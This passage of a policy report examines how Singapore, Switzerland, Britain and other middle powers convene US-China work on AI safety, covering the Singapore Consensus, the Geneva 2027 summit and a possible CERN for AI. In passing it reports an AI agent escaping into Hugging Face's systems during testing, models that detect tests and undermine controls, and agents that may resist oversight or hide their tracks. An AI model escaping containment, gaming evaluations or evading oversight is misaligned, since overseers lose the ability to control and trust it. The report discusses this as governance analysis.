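Singapore also wants to keep buying from both sides. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong cited self-driving cars as an example, Yew reported: two Chinese companies are running commercial trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028. On the same trip to China, Wong cautioned against a world order run by the United States, China and Russia. Singapore thus benefits when the great powers talk, but it could lose if they set the rules for AI among themselves.

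### The 2025 exchange

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and researchers from Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes also took part. All contributed in a personal capacity, so the exchange fits the definition of track 1.5, although no American or Chinese negotiators were listed as participants.

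The meeting came two months after the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that Paris had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

A committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and two Tsinghua professors, wrote a draft before the meeting. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the committee drew on the first International AI Safety Report and on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's institute. All participants received the draft, and the committee revised it over several rounds to keep the points on which most researchers agreed. This method is practical for 100 people, but it gives the committee more influence than anyone who sees the text later.

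The text divides technical safety research into three areas:

- **Assessing risk** means finding out how likely and how serious a harm is. One problem is to build test facilities in which the tester cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see the exact questions.
- **Building trustworthy systems** means deciding how a system should behave, designing it to do so and checking the result. For open models, this includes safeguards that users cannot easily remove, which existing methods do not provide.
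- **Controlling systems after deployment** means watching what they do and intervening when necessary. The hardest problem is how people, or weaker AI systems, can oversee a system that is more capable than they are and may resist.

The second area also includes ways to prevent unwanted distillation, which became one of the sharpest disputes between the two governments in September 2026. Researchers from both countries were able to put it on a common research agenda the year before because the text described it as an engineering problem and contained no accusations.

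### Safety research that rivals can share

The 2025 text calls for competitors to share work in "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. Song and colleagues compare this to how Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety while competing for customers.

The idea comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), published in the month of the exchange. Several of its writers, including Bengio, also contributed to the Consensus. The paper lists four ways cooperation could harm a country: it could speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than the country itself, reveal secrets about other technologies, or give the rival a chance to sabotage jointly built tools.

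A warning about a dangerous model can pass this test. If a company or government discovers that a new system would help criminals anywhere in the world, it may want to warn others so they can protect themselves. It can do that without explaining how to build the system or how to get the dangerous answers out of it.

Techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities fail the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the harmless-looking example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Some developers later built the instruction into their products. A tester who shares such a technique may therefore help a rival improve its model.

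The two sides do not have to benefit equally. Suppose that a Chinese company's agents have a 4 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that would do 100 units of harm to the United States. If American safety advice cut the chance to 2 per cent, the United States would avoid an average of 2 units of harm a year. It should share the advice as long as any help this gives to Chinese developers harms it by less than that. In the early 1960s, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. This gave the Soviet Union free technology but also made Americans safer.

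By these standards, Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification and on common procedures, such as a shared definition of an AI incident, more suitable for rivals than joint work on tests. The Consensus cites their paper but takes a more optimistic view, including some risk evaluations among the areas of mutual interest. The two positions are compatible if rivals limit joint testing to subjects such as false or biased answers, but they are harder to reconcile for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where governments most need good tests.

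### The 2026 Consensus

The second exchange took place from 17 to 19 May 2026, just after Trump's visit to Beijing, and its text appeared in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The table counts everyone named in each text, including the organisers, by employer.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | 8 members, 2 from Chinese institutions | 14 members, 5 from Chinese institutions |
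| People from organisations in mainland China | 15 | 22 |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| People from the largest American AI developers | 11, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | 6, from the same companies except xAI |
| US federal government | Nobody | Nobody |
| Research areas | Assessment, development, control | The same three, and societal resilience |
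| AI agents | Discussed within the main text | Companion report with ten principles |

The most important change in 2026 was the arrival of Chinese companies. In 2025, more than half of the Chinese contributors worked at Tsinghua, and none worked for a company that sold AI models. The next year, people from Alibaba and ByteDance took part alongside people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese institutions also gained more influence over the wording, because an employee of Concordia AI in Beijing became one of the three lead writers. About three dozen people contributed to both texts. Neither text lists the countries included in its total, but new employers in 2026 included India's IT ministry and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi.

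Societal resilience means preparing people and institutions for harms that developers fail to prevent, for example by repairing software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The 2025 text covered it in one paragraph of its chapter on control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives it its own chapter, which includes older material on monitoring and incident response moved from elsewhere. The main reason given was that misuse had grown and prevention was clearly not enough. The document estimates that open models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

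The tone on loss of control also changed. In 2025 the writers thought AI systems were not yet capable enough to escape human control. In 2026 they described systems that undermine controls as a major practical problem for safety testing, partly because some models can tell when they are being tested.

The companion report on agents is closer to practical rules. One of its ten principles is "least privilege", under which an agent receives only the access it needs for its task. Others require an agent to have a traceable identity, keep records that people can check, and stop when someone interrupts it. For each principle, the report describes existing rules in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

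Washington and Beijing could use this material for their incident channel. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, a traceable identity would help the bank's staff find the company responsible and ask it to stop the agent. An agent that hides its tracks might remove its identity, but traceability would still help with ordinary malfunctions. Companies also have a commercial reason to adopt such rules, since customers hesitate to buy agents they do not trust.

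### Research begun because of the texts

The organisers wanted the first text to "spur international research collaboration", according to SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. There is little public evidence that it has done so. In May 2026 Teo welcomed "offers of funding" for projects that the Consensus had prioritised, but did not name a funder, an amount or a project. No later announcement appears to have given these details.

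Singapore plans to spend more than S$1 billion (about US$779 million) on public AI research by 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). But the announcement does not link this money to the Consensus, and Singapore would probably have spent much of it anyway because it wants to be an AI hub.

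The breadth of the texts makes their influence hard to measure. The 2025 document covers almost every kind of technical safety research, from the choice of training data to off-switches, without ranking them. Nearly any new safety project would fit one of its headings, even if the researchers had never read it. The 2026 version is somewhat easier to use because it singles out three urgent subjects (misuse, open models, and systems that resist oversight) and sorts the research by policy area. A grant programme that cited the Consensus, or a joint project by American and Chinese contributors who had met in Singapore, would be much better evidence of influence than another list of priorities.

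### The safety institute and ASEAN

In 2024, Singapore's government made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI safety institute. Much of the institute's published work concerns how models behave in different languages. In one exercise with Japan, testers checked the safety of models in ten languages, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at the 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025). The institute also worked with its South Korean counterpart to test whether agents could do routine office tasks without leaking data.

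This work suits a country between two rivals because it rarely involves the dangerous knowledge that either would want to keep secret. It has also let Singapore include China, which does not belong to the international network of institutes. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by Singaporean officials, lists China among the countries that took part in a red-teaming challenge on regional languages and values. In a similar challenge in 2026, participants from 14 countries looked for data leaks.

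Singapore has also connected its AI rules with those of both powers. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, have compared their frameworks point by point. Yew reported that Premier Li Qiang and Wong welcomed the result on 21 November 2026. Singapore had already matched its testing framework with the risk framework of the US standards agency, NIST.

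A company could use the two comparisons with Singapore's framework to see how Chinese and American expectations relate, though some meaning would be lost. If 80 per cent of the Chinese points had a match in Singapore's framework, and 80 per cent of those had a match in the American one, the company could link only 64 per cent of the Chinese points to American ones.

Singapore also leads much of the AI work of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). IMDA chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, which has published voluntary guides for companies. In January 2025, ministers put the group in charge of coordinating ASEAN's AI projects, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. In Kuala Lumpur later that year, ASEAN leaders announced a regional AI safety network, according to GovInsider's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*.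 Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, which will let it put AI safety on the agenda of ASEAN's meetings with the United States and China.

### Pressure to choose a side

Giving ASEAN a common voice will be harder. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar were founding members of WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation, according to *Five ASEAN countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026). Vietnam signed later in July, bringing the total to six of ASEAN's eleven members. Singapore attended the first summit of Pax Silica, the American-led group, in December 2025. Its digital ministry stressed that the declaration agreed there was non-binding (MDDI, 2025).

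The American government has since taken a stricter view. In August 2026 it drafted a letter telling dozens of countries that it would exclude them from Pax Silica if they also joined the Chinese organisation, according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). The draft, which CNA also quoted, called signing the Pax Silica declaration "a commitment".

Singapore has an invitation to join WAICO. In September its digital ministry, MDDI, told Parliament that it would consider the invitation alongside Singapore's wider international relationships, and that ASEAN had no position on either group. Singapore does not appear to have announced a decision since. If it accepts, it could be excluded from Pax Silica should Washington carry out the threat, but Beijing could see it as less even-handed if it refuses. Delay makes sense for a country whose value as a host depends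 on being welcome in both capitals, though it works only as long as neither power sets a deadline.

Harjani had already called steering between the two powers perhaps the most daunting of Singapore's AI challenges. Companies and scientists from both powers use the meetings, which gives each a small reason to tolerate Singapore's position. That reason would probably matter little in a serious dispute over chips.

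### Scientists instead of negotiators

Singapore acts as a convenor, a role between providing a venue and verifying an agreement. It chooses the subject, invites the participants and supplies some of the writers. The proposals in the texts concern research priorities rather than commitments between governments. The 2026 text calls itself "not a policy document". There is no public sign that Singapore has carried messages about AI between Washington and Beijing or offered them terms.

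Critics can therefore object that Singapore's meetings bring together people who already agree and cannot commit anyone. Events in 2026 support this objection. Trump and Xi agreed to open official talks two days before the second exchange began, and neither government credited Singapore. On 24 September, the day the two presidents met in Washington, Singapore's Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How said that countries could find common ground on testing, incident reporting and communication (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). The United States had proposed an incident notification system to China several days earlier.

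The objection is weaker for technical work. The official talks lack standing technical staff, and the incident channel does not include companies. Singapore has brought employees of American and Chinese AI companies into one room, although their governments are in open dispute. It can do this partly because it does not ask them to negotiate. If American and Chinese officials had to approve every sentence, the text would take longer and might leave out subjects such as distillation and open models.

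The lack of American officials is a more serious weakness than the lack of diplomats. CAICT sent two people in 2026, but the US testing body, CAISI, is not on either list. Singapore works with both countries' technical bodies in other settings. It belongs to the same international network as the United States and has compared rules with CAICT. It could invite testers from CAISI and CAICT to a small meeting on a narrow question, such as how many attempts a tester should make before calling a model safe. Both governments would have to let their staff attend, and Washington might refuse while CAISI's position is so weak. But the meeting would require no treaty or secret test questions, and its results could go directly to the officials who advise Bessent and He.

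## Switzerland and the Geneva summit of 2027

Both powers accept Singapore as a host partly because it has close ties with each of them, while Switzerland appeals to rival states more because it refuses to take part in their wars. Switzerland has long hosted talks and carried messages for other governments, and it will host the next international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

### Neutrality in law and in practice

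The law of neutrality dates from the Hague Conventions of 1907. According to the Swiss foreign ministry's *Neutrality* (FDFA, 2026), a neutral state may not take part in wars between other states, give either side military support or let either side use its territory. It must also treat both sides alike when private companies export military equipment. In return, other states may not violate its territory.

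These duties apply only to wars between states, so they do not govern how Switzerland responds to the AI race. They would matter if the United States and China fought over Taiwan. The Swiss government might then have to decide whether a foreign army that ran its models in a Swiss data centre was using Swiss territory.

In peacetime, neutrality is mostly a matter of policy, and the government chooses measures that make it predictable and credible to others. The Swiss constitution treats neutrality as a means of protecting the country rather than a goal in itself, which leaves the government free to adapt it.

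The government used this freedom after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when it "largely adopted the EU's sanctions", as the Swiss government's *Neutrality Initiative* puts it. Neutral states' duties under the Hague Conventions are military, so the government saw no breach of the law. But in August 2022 Russia turned down a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, because it no longer considered Switzerland neutral.

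On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters rejected a proposal to forbid nearly all sanctions against warring states unless the United Nations had adopted them. More than 70 per cent voted against it. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said afterwards that Switzerland could continue to decide on economic sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

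This flexibility makes Switzerland harder to predict. China cannot be sure that Switzerland would stay out of Western sanctions in a crisis over Taiwan. But Swiss sanctions on Russia have not kept Chinese officials away from Geneva, where they met American officials in May 2024 to discuss AI and in May 2025 to discuss tariffs.

### Good offices

The Swiss government uses the term "good offices" broadly, to include mediation as well as practical help. The FDFA's *Switzerland's good offices* (2025) describes three kinds of work: hosting talks, mediating, and acting as a protecting power, which means representing one state in another after the two have broken off relations.

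Switzerland hosted meetings between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 and between Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin in 2021. Swiss mediators have taken a more active part in other negotiations. Between 2017 and 2019, they helped structure talks between Mozambique's government and the opposition party RENAMO, supplied experts, and kept in touch with both sides until the two reached a peace agreement. The United States and China have less need of such help because both have large diplomatic services and their leaders meet regularly.

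In May 2025 Switzerland had eight mandates as a protecting power. It has represented American interests in Iran since 1980, and it represents Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia. The mandate in Iran continued after the United States and Israel attacked the country in 2026. In March Switzerland closed its embassy in Tehran for safety reasons, but said it could carry out the mandate from anywhere. After embassy staff had begun to return, the Swiss government reported that the channel between the United States and Iran had stayed open throughout.

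Some Swiss politicians doubt the value of this work. Gerhard Pfister, a member of parliament's foreign affairs committee, said that Swiss mediation had helped to stabilise a "murderous" regime in Iran, according to Swissinfo. Defenders of the mandates reply that an open line of communication can prevent a conflict from getting worse.

Switzerland could become useful for AI safety as a protecting power if the United States and China closed their embassies in each other's countries. Swiss diplomats could then pass on a warning that an AI agent had escaped and that this was not an attack. But going through Bern would delay the warning while the agent kept copying itself, so the two governments would do better to keep a direct technical line open and use Switzerland as a backup.

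### What Switzerland did in May 2024

No public evidence shows that Switzerland did more than provide a venue for the US-China talks on AI in May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) names officials and agencies from the two delegations but no Swiss participant. The Chinese account, which Geopolitechs translated, lists one Chinese and two American officials as joint chairs.

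The two powers also seem to have arranged the meeting themselves. US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan set it up during a visit to Bangkok in January 2024, according to The Swiss Times' *China & USA Meet In Geneva* (2024). China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) describes months of preparation by American and Chinese representatives. On the day of the talks, Keaten wrote that it was "not immediately clear" why they were taking place in Geneva (*Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, 2024).

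Swiss diplomats may have helped with the 2024 AI talks in private, but the Swiss government readily takes credit for similar meetings. In its account of good offices, the FDFA says that Switzerland organised the May 2025 trade meeting between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng in Geneva, but it does not mention the AI talks held there a year earlier. The account is not complete, so the omission is only weak evidence that Switzerland had a smaller part in the AI talks.

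The trade meeting mattered more for AI because it began the consultations that now include the AI dialogue. Later in 2025 those consultations moved to London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Britain, Sweden and Spain all belong to NATO, so China evidently did not insist on a neutral host. This fits the historian Stadler's view, in *Does neutrality promote peace?* (2025), that good offices can succeed without neutrality. It also means that either power can easily replace Geneva with another venue.

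### From New Delhi to Geneva

The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, first announced on 25 June 2025 that it intended to host an AI summit. The Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) gave two main reasons: to influence the debate on how to govern AI, and to strengthen the country's position in research and innovation. President Guy Parmelin confirmed the plan in New Delhi on 19 February 2026.

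The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. The Federal Council chose its theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", on 12 August 2026. It also appointed Fabiola Gianotti to coordinate the preparations. Gianotti, a physicist, headed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She will help decide what the summit should achieve and persuade senior people to take part.

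The programme changed between February and August. The table compares Parmelin's remarks in New Delhi, as BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reported them, with the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

| | Parmelin, February 2026 | Federal Council, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | International law and AI | Innovation and trust |
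| Main concern | A few "big powers" could control the technology | People should be able to use AI safely and trust it |
| Smaller states | Should "organise" | Not singled out, but AI should bring progress "for all" |
| Hoped-for result | Global rules that countries commonly accept | Partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches |

The two versions are compatible, and Swiss officials had always wanted to promote innovation too. The day after Parmelin spoke, the Swiss ambassador Schneider (2026) said in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that the government had not yet decided on the summit's focus. Still, the August announcement omits international law, which the government had stressed in June 2025 and February 2026. The Federal Council did not explain why. One effect of the omission is that the United States can attend more easily, since the Trump administration opposes global rules for AI.

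The change also makes it easier for Switzerland to act as a go-between. A country that organises smaller states against the dominance of the big powers has a cause of its own, and Washington and Beijing might both see it as an opponent. Schneider instead promised that the Swiss would "only be the facilitators". That is a safer position for a host, but smaller states may then have to find someone else to represent them. Switzerland could try to do both, for example by asking smaller states what they want from the US-China talks and passing on their answers without endorsing them.

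Parmelin named the United Arab Emirates, which will host the following summit in 2028, as a partner for Geneva, according to ThePrint's *Switzerland to host next edition of AI summit* (2026). Neither country appears to have said what the partnership involves. The partnership could help carry unfinished work from one summit to the next, which matters because each new host has chosen a new theme.

The government has approved a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva". One event, in Lausanne in September 2026, covered digital sovereignty, security and AI governance, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The business network digitalswitzerland is planning another event in Geneva at the time of the summit. These meetings bring in companies and universities, but those announced so far have mostly concerned Switzerland's own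 position, not relations between the United States and China.

### How much room frontier safety has

The second of the summit's two priorities is to foster "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Taken literally, this covers how people use AI after its release, such as a hospital relying on a faulty diagnosis, but not what happens inside a developer's laboratory. The OpenAI agent that escaped into Hugging Face's systems, for example, did so during testing, before any customer could use it.

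Swiss officials have so far emphasised dangers other than loss of control. At the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of the summit, named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that defends human rights online and does not include China. Schneider's speech in New Delhi did not mention frontier models or loss of control either.

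The DiploFoundation, a Swiss organisation that works with the government on digital policy, publishes Digital Watch. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* expresses the hope that Geneva will leave behind "polarised debates about doom or blind acceleration". It argues that governments can deal with much of AI's impact by applying existing law on trade, human rights and security. This is reasonable for discrimination or copyright, but less convincing for loss of control, because existing law rarely specifies how a developer should contain a system during testing.

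Frontier safety could still get a place on the agenda. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the federal communications office OFCOM, says the framework should stay open to new developments. Two serious incidents involving AI agents in 2026 would be good reasons to use that flexibility. Gianotti's experience may also help, since she ran a laboratory where thousands of scientists had to agree on how to measure before they could agree on results.

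Rivals are unlikely to bargain in front of thousands of people, even with a place on the agenda. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants at the New Delhi summit and complaints that companies had captured the event. Geneva will probably be smaller. The Federal Council expects the main event to cost about CHF 6 million and says that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda.

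Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that small meetings of experts will produce solutions, which large summits can later help to spread. It names Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil as countries that could promote the results. On this view, the most useful part of the Geneva summit might be a closed meeting the day before it opens. The Swiss could invite the American and Chinese officials responsible for the incident channel to discuss with a few other governments when a third country should receive a warning. Washington and Beijing have no obvious reason to settle this on their own, and the answer matters to every other government at the summit.

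### A CERN for AI

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for several different plans. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2017 for a large public laboratory that would do AI research for the common good. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, considers a joint project that would work only on safety. The same year, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a "Multinational AGI Consortium", which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. When European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared a European investment plan to CERN in February 2025, she mainly wanted to give European companies and scientists more computing power.

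The Swiss government does not appear to have put any of these plans on the summit's agenda, and Gianotti's appointment is the only visible link with CERN. The comparison is still useful because CERN is the best-known laboratory on neutral ground where scientists from rival blocs worked together.

| What helped CERN | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| European countries could not easily afford the largest accelerators alone | Yes for middle powers, but American and Chinese developers already have large data centres |
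| The research had little direct military or commercial value | No for frontier models, and only partly for safety research |
| Its founding convention requires it to publish its results | Yes for many testing methods, but not for dangerous test questions or the weights of closed models |
| Nobody owns the particles that it studies | No for closed models, which belong to companies, but anyone can study an open one |
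| Member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income | Governments could copy this |

The biggest difference between CERN and a laboratory that trained frontier models is military value. Under its convention, CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements", and its members could accept this because they were not giving up a weapon. A frontier AI laboratory could not credibly make the same promise. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help repair a hospital's network or attack it, and its builders cannot easily separate the two abilities.

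Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, without the United States or the Soviet Union. Cooperation with Soviet physicists grew later, notably through a 1967 agreement on experiments at an accelerator in Serpukhov, south of Moscow. CERN's history therefore supports a plan in which middle powers build a laboratory first and invite American and Chinese scientists later, but it gives little support to the idea that the United States and China would found one together.

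Being based in Switzerland did not keep CERN out of politics. In November 2024, while Gianotti was in charge, it ended its cooperation with Russia because of the war in Ukraine. It kept its agreement with an international institute in the Russian town of Dubna, so some scientific contact continued. Before sending researchers to a similar AI laboratory, the Chinese government would want to know whether member states could expel them in a crisis.

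A laboratory that did only safety research would avoid some of these problems. It could study how to test models, contain agents and check whether a state is keeping an agreement. But Ho and colleagues warned that companies may refuse to share their models, and that safety researchers who leave a company for the laboratory lose daily contact with the most advanced systems. The laboratory could begin with open models, which both powers' scientists can already examine, but its researchers would then know least about closed models, which are usually the most capable.

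Switzerland has some of the resources for such work. Its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model, in 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, which gives a total of about 6 × 10²⁴, below the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Switzerland can therefore train a serious research model but is not close to building a frontier one.

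The developers trained Apertus on American chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips Switzerland could buy, while largely exempting 18 closer partners. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect, but in August it imposed a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, which it later agreed to cut to 15 per cent. The notice for C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* conference, one of the Road to Geneva events, cites American export controls on frontier models in early 2026 as another shock to countries that depend on those models.

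Switzerland's dependence gives it a strong interest in stable relations between the two powers and does not prevent Swiss officials from hosting a meeting. It matters much more for a laboratory, because Chinese scientists would have reason to doubt the laboratory's neutrality if the US government could cut off its chips or its access to models. The founding states could reduce this risk by buying the computers in advance and starting with models they had already downloaded, so that no government could stop the first experiments by withdrawing a licence.

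## Other states that seek a brokering role

Most countries that want a role in US-China relations on AI depend, like Switzerland, on technology that one of the two powers controls. Commentators call these countries "bridges", "swing states" or "middle powers", but the labels don't distinguish between three different strategies. A broker helps the two powers deal with each other. A hedging state avoids committing to either. A coalition builder acts with other countries without waiting for the two powers to agree.

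Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a hospital network in Seoul. As a broker, the South Korean government would propose that Washington and Beijing warn third countries, as well as each other, about such agents. As a hedger, it would make sure its hospitals could switch to a Chinese model if American ones became unavailable. As a coalition builder, it would agree with Japan and Canada on a test that agents must pass before hospitals in the three countries may buy them. Only the proposal about warnings would change how the United States and China deal with each other.

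A government can pursue all three strategies, but they interfere with one another. A government that hedges tries not to offend either power, but one that vouches for safety promises must sometimes report that a promise is inadequate. A coalition has its own demands, so its members may end up bargaining with the two powers instead of mediating between them.

### The swing-state argument

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that hedging can lead to brokerage. The paper is about "technological swing states", which have real technical capacity and flexible ties to both powers but cannot impose rules on others.

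Tran notes that nobody can fully explain why a large AI model produces a particular output, and that tools for explaining outputs afterwards can give contradictory reasons for the same one. Companies and governments also deliberately withhold information for commercial and military reasons. Regulators therefore check procedures, such as audits and incident reports, much as drug regulators approve medicines based on trials without knowing exactly how the medicines work. Tran concludes that when the two powers cannot verify each other's claims, countries with trusted procedures can certify and mediate between them.

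South Korea is an example of "delay and hedging". A country that joins one power's technological camp has to change its standards, suppliers and export rules, and cannot easily recover the cost. Suppose joining the American camp is worth 10 to Seoul if Washington stays a reliable supplier and −20 if Washington later cuts it off, which Seoul considers 40 per cent likely. Joining now is then worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). If Seoul waits, it loses 2 in business but can find out whether Washington is reliable before deciding whether to join, so waiting is worth 4 (0.6 × 10 − 2). If Washington imposes a penalty of 8 on every country that does not join at once, waiting is worth −4 and Seoul does better to join immediately.

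More than half of South Korea's semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories there. After the United States restricted exports of chip equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let the two companies keep supplying those factories with American machines. Tran convincingly describes the waivers as a way to gain time for expensive decisions. But in August 2025 the US government announced it would end them, and it later replaced them with annual approvals.

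The Korean case does not show brokerage. Seoul negotiated with Washington for its own companies, and its leverage came from memory chips, not from the difficulty of explaining AI models. The chronology is also weak, because two of the three Korean responses Tran lists to American threats in mid-2025, a favoured status under a US chip rule and a Korean law on AI, date from January of that year. The Trump administration had rescinded the chip rule by May, as Bhandari (2026) notes in *India Signs the Pax Silica*.

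Singapore is an example of "selective alignment", working with different partners on different subjects without joining either camp. Tran points to its testing and certification schemes, and to the undersea cables and data centres that make its rules matter to the region. This case fits the theory best, since Singapore has compared its AI framework with both American and Chinese ones. Still, Tran gives no example of the United States or China changing a rule or accepting a claim because Singapore had certified it.

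India's strategy is "normative intermediation", or changing what other governments think AI policy is for. Tran argues that India used its 2023 G20 presidency to move the discussion from precaution towards development and inclusion, with slogans such as "AI for All". Tran predicted that India's 2026 summit would extend this influence, and the United States and China both signed the summit's declaration. However, most governments at such meetings have no frontier AI developers and would probably have asked for more focus on development even without India's influence. Agreement on the benefits of AI also does not resolve the disputes between the United States and China.

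Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start, and that the paper does not offer a full causal theory or assume that the governments acted on a deliberate strategy. This makes the argument hard to test. All three countries had some success, and the paper does not compare them with a country that tried the same strategies and failed.

Recent events have also left these states less room to move between the American and Chinese sides. *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) reports that Singapore and South Korea signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led technology group, in December 2025. India followed in February. None of the three is among the 37 members of WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation, listed in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European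 project on Chinese standards. The declaration is non-binding, so their choice was not final, but all three leaned towards the American side.

The draft American letter against joining both groups works like the penalty in the example. The text published by The Jerusalem Post says, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan, the only country then known to have joined both, would have the most to lose. But Washington's own conduct gives countries a reason to keep hedging. *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (Axios, 2026) reported experts' view that erratic decisions about who may use American models were hurting efforts to sell them abroad.

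### Britain

Britain has a better claim than any of the swing states to have brought the two powers together. A week before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak defended his invitation to China, saying that a serious strategy had to try to engage "all of the world's leading AI powers" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). His predecessor, Liz Truss, had urged him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). China attended and signed the declaration, which British officials had drafted.

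Britain both convened talks and wrote proposals. Conditions were favourable because Biden and Xi were about to agree to hold official AI talks. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* credited Britain with starting a worldwide conversation, but gave it little chance of leading the creation of a regime that included both the United States and China.

Britain gained its own channel to Beijing in May 2025, when British and Chinese officials held talks on AI. The United States and China had no official AI talks at the time. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, chaired the meeting with Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For the Geneva talks a year earlier, China had used the department that manages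 relations with the United States. Its choice of arms control officials this time suggests that Beijing saw Britain more as a partner for discussing rules. The published results were modest. The two sides agreed to stay in touch on global governance and to help developing countries.

Britain and China appear to have met again on 20 May 2026, the day after China formally announced its dialogue with the United States. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) names the same two chairs as at the earlier meeting. No public evidence suggests that Britain used either meeting to carry a message from Washington.

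Britain knows more about American AI models than most governments do, which is its greatest asset as a broker but also limits its acceptability to Beijing. Its AI Security Institute tests powerful models before their release, and found in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Britain has this access because American companies trust it, and it is a close US ally that has signed the Pax Silica declaration. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that it might withhold findings or pass information to Washington.

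The institute has drawn Britain towards coalition-building. After the Mythos test, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with France, Germany, Canada and other "middle powers", Reuters reported. A July 2026 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment recommends backing British companies that could help the country bargain with the United States and China for their technology, which would mean acting on its own behalf rather than mediating between them. The government has still kept its channel with China open. In June, Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper offered deeper cooperation on AI during a visit to Beijing, according to the Chinese government.

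*How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) described AI safety as one of the few areas in which Britain and China could cooperate. The institute could start by comparing methods on open Chinese models, which testers in both countries can already run.

### South Korea and India

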